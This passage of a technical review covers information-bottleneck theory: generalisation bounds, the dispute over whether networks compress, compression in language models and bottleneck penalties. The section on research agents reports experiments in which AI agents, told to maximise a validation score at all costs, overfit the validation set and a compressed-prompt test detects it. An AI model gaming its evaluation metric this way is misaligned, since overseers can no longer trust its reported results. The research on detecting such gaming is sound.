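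The hidden factors are a bigger problem. Suppose there are 2^40 equally likely inputs, half with each label, T is an exact copy of X, and the decoder memorises the training set. The encoder is fixed, so the first theorem applies, and the surplus information is 39 bits. With 50,000 examples and G₃ set to 1, the main term is 2.3%, but the gap is 50% because the network has to guess on almost every new input. With ten million examples, the main term falls to 0.16% and the gap is still 50%. The hidden factors must therefore make up the difference, growing about as fast as √n until the sample covers a large part of the 2^40 inputs. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits their growth only as n goes to infinity, but no realistic sample comes near that limit.

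Sefidgaran and colleagues suspected this from the formulas. G₃ is built from about 2^H(T|Y) terms and stays small only under an assumption about how quickly these terms shrink when sorted by size. They also found that G₂ includes H(T|X,Y) and H(E|S). Adding these to the two information terms gives H(T|Y) + H(E), so the bound does not tighten when noise removes information from T, which is how a variational bottleneck compresses. Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on H(T|X,Y) and point out that this term is zero for deterministic encoders.

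Another objection is that I(E;S) may grow with the training set. If it grows in proportion to n, as it does for an encoder that stores every label, the bound does not shrink to zero as n grows. The theorem identifies two quantities to keep small, but it does not show that ordinary training keeps them small.

### Correlations with the measured gap

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether the main terms of their bound rise and fall with the generalization gap, but not whether the bound gives usable percentages. To estimate I(E;S), they fitted a normal distribution to the weights along the training path and compared these distributions across training sets.

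Their first test used the 216 small networks whose I(X;T) they had held near one value. They discarded the 36 that fitted fewer than 85% of their 50 training points. Among the remaining 180, I(X;T|Y) had a linear correlation of 0.384 with the gap in loss. Adding the encoder term, rescaled to the same average as I(X;T|Y), raised the correlation to 0.413. The unscaled sum, which is what the theorem contains, had a correlation of only 0.021 because the encoder term was so much larger than I(X;T|Y). With 180 networks, a correlation of about 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.06, so an improvement of 0.03 is weak evidence that the encoder term matters.

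The second test used 540 deeper networks, each trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows how estimates of each measure correlate with the gap in loss.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.212 | 0.848 |
| I(X;T), smallest over layers | 0.720 | 0.715 |
| I(X;T\|Y), smallest over layers | 0.706 | 0.700 |
| I(S;W), whole network | 0.292 | 0.537 |
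| I(X;T\|Y) + I(E;S), smallest over layers | 0.851 | 0.863 |

The combined measure predicts the size of the gap clearly better than any single measure, but it ranks the networks only slightly better than the plain average of I(X;T), at 0.863 against 0.848. Its performance depends heavily on taking the smallest value over layers, as in the theorem. Averaging it over layers instead gives a linear correlation of only 0.278. When the researchers set the noise behind the estimates of I(X;T) by a different method, the correlations were lower, but the best combined measure still beat the best single one.

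### Describing training and test representations together

Sefidgaran and colleagues replaced both information terms with one description length. Take the training set and an equally large test set, and pass all 2n inputs through the trained encoder. A prior Q then has to describe the 2n representations. Q may depend on the inputs, the labels and the encoder, but it must be symmetric: swapping the representations of two examples with the same label must leave the probability unchanged. The description length, MDL, is the average divergence between the actual distribution of the representations and Q. For K classes, their theorem gives, on average and for any decoder,

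gap ≤ 2 √[(2 MDL + K + 2) / n].

A symmetric prior cannot treat training and test examples differently, so an encoder that does has a long description. With the label-storing encoder, about a quarter of the representations in each class are wrong, all in the test half. A symmetric prior has to spread its probability over every arrangement of the wrong bits, which gives a description length of about 1.1 nats per training example. The resulting bound is about 300%, which is vacuous. An encoder that outputs the correct label for every input has a description length of zero, and with 50,000 examples and two classes its bound is 1.8%.

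The symmetric prior also gives large bounds for harmless encoders. Suppose an encoder outputs the wrong label for 10% of inputs, equally often in training and test data. Its gap is zero, but describing which representations are wrong takes 0.65 nats per training example, and the bound is 228%. For a deterministic encoder, the description length per training example is about twice the surplus information, however large n is, so this plain form of the bound shrinks as n grows only if T contains almost nothing beyond the label. The lossy form describes a rounded encoder and adds the resulting change in the gap. It can be tighter and stays finite for continuous representations, but it requires finding a rounded encoder that has a short description and nearly the same gap.

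The 2025 paper sharpens the dependence on MDL. If the training error is zero, the gap is at most about MDL/n plus terms that are small for large samples. An MDL of 0.01 nats per training example then gives about 1%, compared with 28% from the 2024 formula. (The 2025 paper quotes that formula without the leading 2, which would make it 14%.)

Sefidgaran and colleagues also turned MDL into a training penalty. The prior for each class is a mixture of normal distributions that adapts during training, and the penalty is larger for representations that fit the mixture badly. With a small convolutional encoder, they reached a test accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 68.1%, compared with 62.6% for the variational bottleneck and 61.2% without a penalty. With a larger encoder, ResNet18, the figures were 84.8%, 82.9% and 82.4%. These gains are useful, but they do not test the bound, because no test examples are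 available during training. The penalty therefore covers only the training half of the description and cannot detect an encoder that treats the two halves differently.

### From the encoder term to the length of the weights

A shorter route to I(E;S) goes through the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that the information an encoder has about the training set cannot exceed the encoder's own entropy, which cannot exceed the entropy of its weights. By Shannon's source coding theorem, that entropy is at most the average length of any code for the weights. So

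I(E;S) ≤ H(E) ≤ H(W) ≤ average description length of W,

where W takes values in a finite-precision set. If a network's weights have a short description, the encoder term in the 2023 theorem is small. The converse fails, because weights that need a long description may owe most of it to things unrelated to the training set, such as a random starting point.

Finding the shortest description of millions of weights is impractical, so Yang and colleagues instead measure the regret of a code for the training labels. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels of n training inputs. Both already have the inputs, the training procedure, and the network with its starting weights. Alice encodes the first block of labels using equal probabilities for all classes. Both then train on that block, and the network's predictions give a more efficient code for the next block. They repeat this through 40 blocks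 of increasing size. The total number of bits sent is the prequential code length. The regret is this total minus the final network's log loss, in bits, on all the training labels.

For a coin of unknown bias, the standard version of this code has a regret of about 7 bits after 10,000 tosses, so learning one parameter adds about 7 bits to the code length. Alice never sends the weights, but Bob can reproduce them by training on the labels he has received.

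Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the mutual information between the weights and the training labels, given the inputs. Regret is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the final network gives the training labels over the probability that the prequential code gives them. The proof assumes that the numerator is at least the labels' conditional probability given the inputs and the final weights. Replacing the numerator with this conditional probability therefore gives a lower bound on the regret. Bayes' rule splits the bound into two terms, one that averages to the mutual information and one that averages to a divergence, which is never negative.

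A network that assigns probability 1 to every training label always meets the assumption, but one that underfits may not. Nobody can check the assumption directly for a real network. The result also leaves out what the weights learn from the inputs alone, so regret is not an upper bound on the full I(S;W).

### Regret as a bound and as a predictor

Yang and colleagues turn this result into a generalisation bound, using a theorem by Blum and Langford from 2003. Their prior has to cover both the weights and the way the pooled examples divide into m training and n test examples. Specifying the division adds a term equal to the logarithm of the number of possible divisions, and that term alone makes the bound useless. Suppose a fixed labelling of the pool is wrong on exactly n examples. A random division puts all of them in the test set with probability one over the number of divisions. The bound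 can only exclude events less likely than a threshold, and here the threshold is lower than that probability even if the regret is zero. The bound therefore allows an error rate of 100% on the test set for every network. The version for randomised training has the same defect.

Regret predicts the generalization gap very well. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings as Kawaguchi and colleagues. Regret had a linear correlation of 0.921 with the gap in loss and 0.917 with the gap in error rate, and the rank correlations were 0.878 and 0.885. They compare regret with a combined measure whose linear correlation with the loss gap was 0.844, but they leave out a slightly better variant that reached 0.851. Regret had a higher correlation than both, and its lead was larger on error rates, where the better variant reached 0.756. In 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100,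 which has 100 classes, the correlations were also above 0.9. Three of those networks had negative regret because they fitted less than a quarter of their training labels.

Part of this success follows from how the measure is defined. The prequential code scores each block of labels before the network has trained on them, so each block serves as held-out data for the network trained on the earlier blocks. Regret divided by n is the average held-out loss during training minus the final training loss. The generalisation gap differs only in using the final network's held-out loss. Quantities this similar should correlate strongly, whether or not the weights have compressed anything. Regret is still useful because it needs no examples beyond the training set and avoids estimating mutual information, which did not finish within 48 hours on CIFAR-100.

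### A research agent limited to a few tokens

Model compression is easiest to enforce when the information has to pass through a short message. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this to AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent that tries hundreds of models and keeps the one with the best validation score may overfit the validation set, even though no model trains on it. The validation set therefore takes the place of S here, and the relevant quantity is how much the chosen model depends on it.

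In their experiment, one agent, the explorer, trained models and saw their validation scores. A second wrote a prompt of at most B tokens summarising the explorer's strategy. A third, the reproducer, received only this prompt and the training data, and trained its own model. All the validation information in the reproducer's model had to come through the prompt. There are only so many prompts, so the old argument that counts functions applies. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a vocabulary of V tokens, the reproducer's validation loss differs from its expected loss by at most

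√{[(B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)] / (2n)}.

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6.2 percentage points for 50,000 validation examples and 19.6 for 5,000. Bertran and colleagues consider it loose because it counts every string of tokens equally, although the prompts are terse notes on model size, optimiser and batch size.

The experiment covered eight tasks, from census data to language modelling. The explorer set a new best validation score 41 times. In 38 of those cases, a reproducer with a 32-token prompt came within 5% of that score or beat it. In one language-modelling run, the strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but not to 8. With an empty prompt, reproducers did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts contained useful information.

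Then they made the agents overfit on purpose, by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate held-out data. None of these 38 results could be reproduced from a 128-token prompt, so the test caught all the overfitting. It also gave false alarms on six of the other 64. The test was fairly easy, because many of these agents had trained on validation examples, which a reproducer without those examples cannot copy.

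In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model's validation score had improved on the best so far. Bertran and colleagues call this input compression, but it limits feedback about a whole data set and is unrelated to I(X;T). With at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements, about 14 million sequences of answers can lead to the last improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, this count limits the difference between validation and expected accuracy to 4.7 percentage points. The guarantee covers the explorer's own models, and explorers with this restricted feedback did as well on held-out data as those that saw full scores.

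The prompt experiment's guarantee covers only the validation loss of the reproducer's model. The reproducer trains on the full training set and may memorise it, as any network can. Both guarantees also assume that the agents had no other access to the validation set. The language model behind them may have seen some of these public data sets in its own training, in which case the agents could have information about the validation set whatever the limit on the prompt. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on data collected after the language model's training ended.

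## Whether trained networks compress, and whether it helps them generalise

The bounds in the last two sections are tight only if a network keeps few bits about its inputs or its training set, and they do not show that ordinary training produces such a network. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that it does. They claimed that networks first learn to fit their labels and then compress their inputs, and that this compression is why they do well on new data. Evidence for the first claim is not by itself evidence for the second, because a network could compress and still overfit, or generalise without compressing.

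### Two phases in a small tanh network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, chose a task small enough to list every input. The inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, and the label was a yes-or-no function of the string, with a little randomness near the boundary between the two labels. The networks had up to seven layers of tanh units, narrowing from 12 units to 2, and the loss had no term that rewarded compression. They estimated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for each layer by sorting each unit's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and counting which inputs landed in which combination of bins. They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and plotted each layer as a point in the information plane, a chart with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other.

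The layers of all 50 networks followed similar paths. They gained relevant information for a few hundred epochs (passes through the training set), and then their input information fell over thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

Their explanation rests on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each weight update from a small batch of examples. Until about epoch 350, the average gradient was much larger than its variation between batches. After that the variation was larger, and they argued that the weights then drift at random, limited only by the need to keep the training error low. This drift would tend to destroy information about the input that the labels do not require. They also argued that the time this takes grows exponentially with the amount of information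 removed, which would explain why depth helps. If removing ΔI nats takes e^ΔI units of time, one layer needs about 403 units to remove 6 nats, while six layers that remove 1 nat each need about 16 in total. In their experiments, a network with six hidden layers had all the relevant information at its output within 400 epochs, while a network with one hidden layer had not reached that level after 10,000.

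One of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own results counts against the claim that compression causes generalisation. When they trained networks on only 5% of the inputs, the networks still fitted and then compressed, but compression reduced the layers' information about the label. This information was computed from the true distribution, so the networks were getting worse on new inputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this overfitting largely to the compression phase.

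They got similar paths with a second artificial rule. On MNIST they checked only the gradients and did not measure mutual information, although later papers sometimes cite the work as a result about MNIST.

### ReLU units, and compression with overfitting

In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU units in place of tanh, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy recount. The ReLU network classified about as well, but the input information of its hidden layers rose throughout training. Only its final layer, which used sigmoid units, compressed. They found the same contrast on handwritten digits, and again between two smoother activation functions, one that levels off at both ends and one that levels off at only one end.

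They concluded that the compression came from units that saturate at both ends. The neuron from the section on latent capacity, with inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, is an example. As its weight grows from 1 to 5, its tanh outputs crowd together near −1 and 1, and the binned estimate falls from 2 bits to 1. For a ReLU neuron with the same inputs, the estimate rises. Its largest output at a weight of 5 is 15, so the example uses 100 bins between 0 and 15. At a weight of 0.1, only the input 3 gets out of the lowest bin, and the estimate is 0.81 bits. At a weight of 5, the inputs 1 and 3 have bins of their own, and the estimate is 1.5 bits. Weights usually grow during training, and this growth appears as compression in a tanh network and as the reverse in a ReLU network.

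Saxe and colleagues also tested directly whether compression causes generalisation. They trained linear networks to imitate another linear network, a setting in which both the test error and the mutual information (with a little added noise) have exact formulas. A network that generalised well did not compress. When they matched the size of the network to the number of training examples, it overfitted badly, but its path in the information plane looked the same. They then trained the original tanh network on 30% of the inputs, and it compressed even though it overfitted. So compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. The overfitted tanh network did have less relevant information than the one trained on 85% of the inputs, which suggests that I(X;T) cannot explain generalisation without I(T;Y).

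Finally, they replaced stochastic gradient descent with gradient descent on the whole training set, which has no batch noise. The tanh networks still compressed and the ReLU networks still did not, so random drift of the weights cannot explain the compression. The gradient's signal-to-noise ratio dropped in every network they tried, whether or not the network compressed.

The dispute then turned to how to measure mutual information. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on ICLR's public review site with a ReLU network that did show two phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still saw no compression. Another group applied its own estimator to the disputed ReLU network and saw both phases. By 2020, according to a review cited by Lorenzen and colleagues, six studies had observed compression, six had not,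 and nine had mixed results.

### Compression as clustering

For deterministic networks of this kind, the true I(X;T) is constant or infinite, so none of these curves showed it changing. To find out what the binned curves did show, Goldfeld and colleagues studied the noisy networks from the section on latent capacity, whose I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights. They could estimate it accurately only for small networks, because the number of samples any estimator needs grows exponentially with the layer's width.

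In a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network, I(X;T) fell over a long stretch of training. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy compare its curve with plots of where the 4,096 inputs sit in the last hidden layer at various epochs. As inputs with the same label gather into tight clusters, the noise makes the members of a cluster indistinguishable, and I(X;T) falls.

Deterministic networks cluster too, and the binned estimate falls when they do, because for these networks it equals the entropy of the occupied bins. If each of the 4,096 inputs has its own combination of bins, the entropy is 12 bits. If the inputs have gathered into two equal clusters, each within one combination, it is 1 bit. The 2017 curves therefore recorded a real change in the geometry of the representation, not in mutual information.

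Goldfeld and colleagues also trained networks in a way that prevented tight clusters, and some of these generalised better than networks trained without this constraint. This is stronger evidence about cause than any of the training curves, because the experimenters changed the clustering themselves. The experiment covered only small networks, but it is enough to show that tighter clusters do not always help.

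### Exact values in networks with 8-bit activations

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem in a different way, by rounding every activation to one of 256 levels during training, so that each layer received only the rounded values from the layer before. Mutual information can then be computed exactly by counting. This rounding resembles binning, except that binning after training discards detail that the network still uses.

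On the 2017 task, with 50 training runs for each activation function, the output layer fitted and then compressed in both the tanh and the ReLU networks. The last hidden layer of the tanh network also compressed, but its earlier layers kept nearly all the information throughout, and no hidden layer of the ReLU network compressed. Saxe and colleagues were therefore right about ReLU networks, and the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw near the output of a tanh network was not just a product of binning.

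The output layer had to compress the input. Its two values must add up to 1, so at 8-bit precision it has about 256 states and can carry at most 8 of the input's 12 bits. A hidden layer of three units can carry up to 24 bits, so it did not have to compress.

On handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks with ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. These networks showed small compression phases at around epoch 1,500, but their accuracy reached only about 90%. Wider networks were more than 95% accurate, and their information stayed at its maximum in every layer but the last. A layer as narrow as two units was necessary for compression because two 8-bit units have 65,536 states, slightly fewer than the 70,000 images in the data set, while four units have more than four billion. With 4-bit activations, more layers lost information and the curves looked like the binned ones, but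 the networks fitted the data less well. In these experiments, the networks that lost a measurable amount of information mostly classified worse.

In 2025 Charles Westphal, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi changed the quantity being measured instead of the estimator. They rebuilt the bottleneck around synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. If Y is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, for example, neither bit alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so all their information about Y is synergistic. Westphal and colleagues reported compression phases under this measure in many architectures, including ReLU networks. This doesn't support the 2017 claim about training, which concerned I(X;T), and it leaves open whether compression causes better generalisation.

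### Language models during pre-training

Until recently, almost all of this evidence came from small networks. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied large language models in *Learning is Forgetting*, using saved checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Sorting thousands of units into bins would need too much memory, so they used an estimator that looks only at the direction of each activation vector. It works in four steps:

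1. Draw 100 random directions in the layer's activation space.
2. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a sample of text, compute the cosine between its activation vector and each of the 100 directions, and convert the cosines into 100 probabilities that favour the nearest directions.
3. Average the probabilities over all tokens and take the entropy of the result, divided by log 100 so that it lies between 0 and 1.
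4. Do the same separately for each value of X, and subtract the average of these entropies from the overall one to get I(X;T).

The final figure is an average over all layers. In a language model, X is the text so far and Y is the text that follows, but most long passages occur only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore reduced X to the last one to four tokens and Y to the same number of following tokens. They used 10,000 samples of web text.

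The 7-billion-parameter model showed two phases. I(X;T) and the relevant information both rose early in training, then I(X;T) began a long decline at about the time the prediction loss started to flatten. During the decline, the relevant information held steady when X and Y were single tokens but fell when they were three or four tokens long. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, and the pattern in the 7-billion model also held with a different text sample and with half as many random directions. The 1-billion model went through the first phase but then oscillated and moved slowly away from what Conklin and colleagues call the bound.

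Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters before it can compress a given body of data. Smol LM2, another open family, fits this suggestion, since its models have 1.7 billion parameters or fewer and none of them approached the bound. A third family, Pythia, does not fit, because its 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while its 6.9-billion one was still expanding late in training. They point out that Pythia's training text was only 7.5% as long as that of the 1-billion OLMo2 model, so the larger Pythia model may not have trained for long enough. That is plausible, but these few models differ in both size and training data, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects.

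Computing the true bottleneck curve for natural language was infeasible, so Conklin and colleagues used the diagonal where I(T;Y) equals I(X;T) as their "bound". They scored each model by the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which is the share of the input information kept in T that is relevant to Y. When Y is noisy, even the best possible encoder cannot reach a ratio of 1. In the flipped-bit example, the optimal encoder has a ratio of 0.63 when it keeps 0.119 bits and 0.53 when it keeps everything, so a model could raise its score just by moving along the true curve towards keeping less.

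Reducing X to a few tokens also means that the activations can carry information about Y that those tokens lack, because the activations depend on the whole preceding passage. The data-processing inequality then no longer prevents estimates from crossing the diagonal. Some of the four-token estimates cross it, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data. Their curves most directly show that activation directions become less specific to the current token during training, which is closer to the clustering result than to a fall in I(X;T) for whole inputs.

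They also compared 47 finished models on the average of six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

| Measure of the model's representations | Rank correlation with benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Input information, I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| Relevant information, I(T;Y) | 0.08 |
| Ratio of relevant to input information | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people prefer | 0.76 |

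With 47 models, a correlation of 0.52 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.70, and even that is too narrow because the models come from only six families and those in the same family are similar. The ratio did not predict instruction-following (0.07), whereas preference information did (0.39). Benchmark averages measure ability, not the gap between training and test loss. Newer models with better data and more post-training could well have better scores and different representations. The correlations may be useful for choosing between checkpoints, as Conklin and colleagues propose, but they don't show that compressing a model's representations would improve it.

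### Surplus information in model outputs

Even if a language model compresses during training, it can still retain a lot of information about its input at the end. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models an image and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a certain object. An ideal bottleneck for this question would keep a single bit. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recover other facts about the image from the models' internal activations and from their logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token.

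The table shows how often probes on LLaVA-7B, one of the models, correctly identified properties of the object in question in computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

| What the probe receives | Colour | Shape | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Internal activations, best layer | 81% | 100% | 80% | 85% |
| Logits of "yes" and "no" | 14% | 34% | 52% | 55% |
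| As many top logits as the model has layers | 78% | 86% | 67% | 70% |
| Fifteen times as many | 81% | 100% | 74% | 83% |

The two logits that decide the answer contain almost no information about the object's properties, but a few dozen logits contain a lot. Some of this information comes from the question, which always named the shape and often the colour. But probes also recovered properties the question never mentioned and, to a lesser extent, facts about other objects in the background. When the question about an everyday photograph concerned something else, a probe given twice as many logits as LLaVA has layers correctly predicted whether a person was present 84% of the time.

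Fedzechkina and colleagues were mainly concerned with privacy, because many commercial services reveal the top 20 logits. Probes limited to those 20 did worse but still beat chance on many properties, and as few as 100 queries were enough to train one that did.

This contradicts the picture of later layers as nearly minimal summaries. It is still consistent with the language-model result, because a model can lose input information during training and have plenty of surplus left. The surplus may remain because a general-purpose model has no single Y. The same activations have to support a yes-or-no answer, a caption or a follow-up question, and a fact that is surplus for one of these is relevant for another. The models answer such questions well on clean images despite the surplus, but the study did not vary the surplus to test its effect. Probes show what a linear classifier can read, which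 is a form of usable information, but not what the model uses.

### Adding a penalty for input information

Training curves cannot show that compression causes generalisation, and neither can correlations such as those across 540 networks in the previous section. Showing this requires an experiment that changes the amount of compression and nothing else. Experimenters usually try to do this by training the same network with and without a bottleneck penalty.

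The variational bottleneck provided the first results of this kind for deep networks. According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, the 2016 paper on the method found that its networks generalised better than comparison models and were more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. The deterministic networks in the comparison misclassified all of these inputs. Stronger compression made the networks more robust. With a fairly heavy penalty, at β = 10 in the present notation, the network's error rate was only 3.44%, even though the noise was large enough to hide which image a given T came from.

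Later gains in accuracy have been modest. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sefidgaran and colleagues, for example, the variational penalty added 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. The penalty also comes with injected noise and limits on the size of the activations, and either can regularise a network by itself. Such a comparison can therefore show that the combination helps, but not that the lower I(X;T) causes the gain.

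In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) applied a penalty to concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. The concept layer is T. Such models tend to be less accurate than ordinary classifiers, and their concept scores often contain extra information about the image, which makes the concepts a misleading explanation. The penalty is meant to remove that information.

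They compared each type of model with a penalised version of the same capacity, averaging five runs. The table shows label accuracy on photographs of birds and of other animals for four of the seven types they tested. The penalised models in the table use the version of the penalty that estimates I(X;T) directly.

| Type of concept model | Birds, no penalty | Birds, penalty | Animals, no penalty | Animals, penalty |
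|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts, stages trained separately | 64.4% | 69.1% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Graded concepts, stages trained together | 70.8% | 72.6% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| IntCEM | 75.9% | 77.3% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| AR-CBM | 76.1% | 77.4% | 88.4% | 87.9% |

On birds, all seven types of model improved, by between 0.5 and 4.7 points, but most of the gap to an ordinary classifier without concepts, which reached 91.9%, remained. On animals, four types improved and three got worse, none by more than half a point. On a third set of photographs, of assorted objects, the two basic types with graded concepts gained 6.3 and 5.6 points. Galliamov and colleagues write that the penalised models "consistently outperform" the originals, which is true for the birds but not for the animals.

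The design is a fair test of whether adding the penalty improves accuracy, and on two of the three data sets it did. Whether compression was responsible is harder to say, because of how the other version of their penalty works. That version never estimates I(X;T). It replaces the information terms with a bound, and the resulting training loss is

label loss + (1 − w)(concept loss − concept entropy),

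where w is the weight on compression. Raising w therefore reduces the pressure to get the concepts right, which could improve label accuracy without any compression. On the bird photographs this version gained between 0.4 and 4.5 points, about the same as the version that penalises I(X;T) directly. A control that only lowered the weight on the concept loss would show how much of the gain comes from that change alone.
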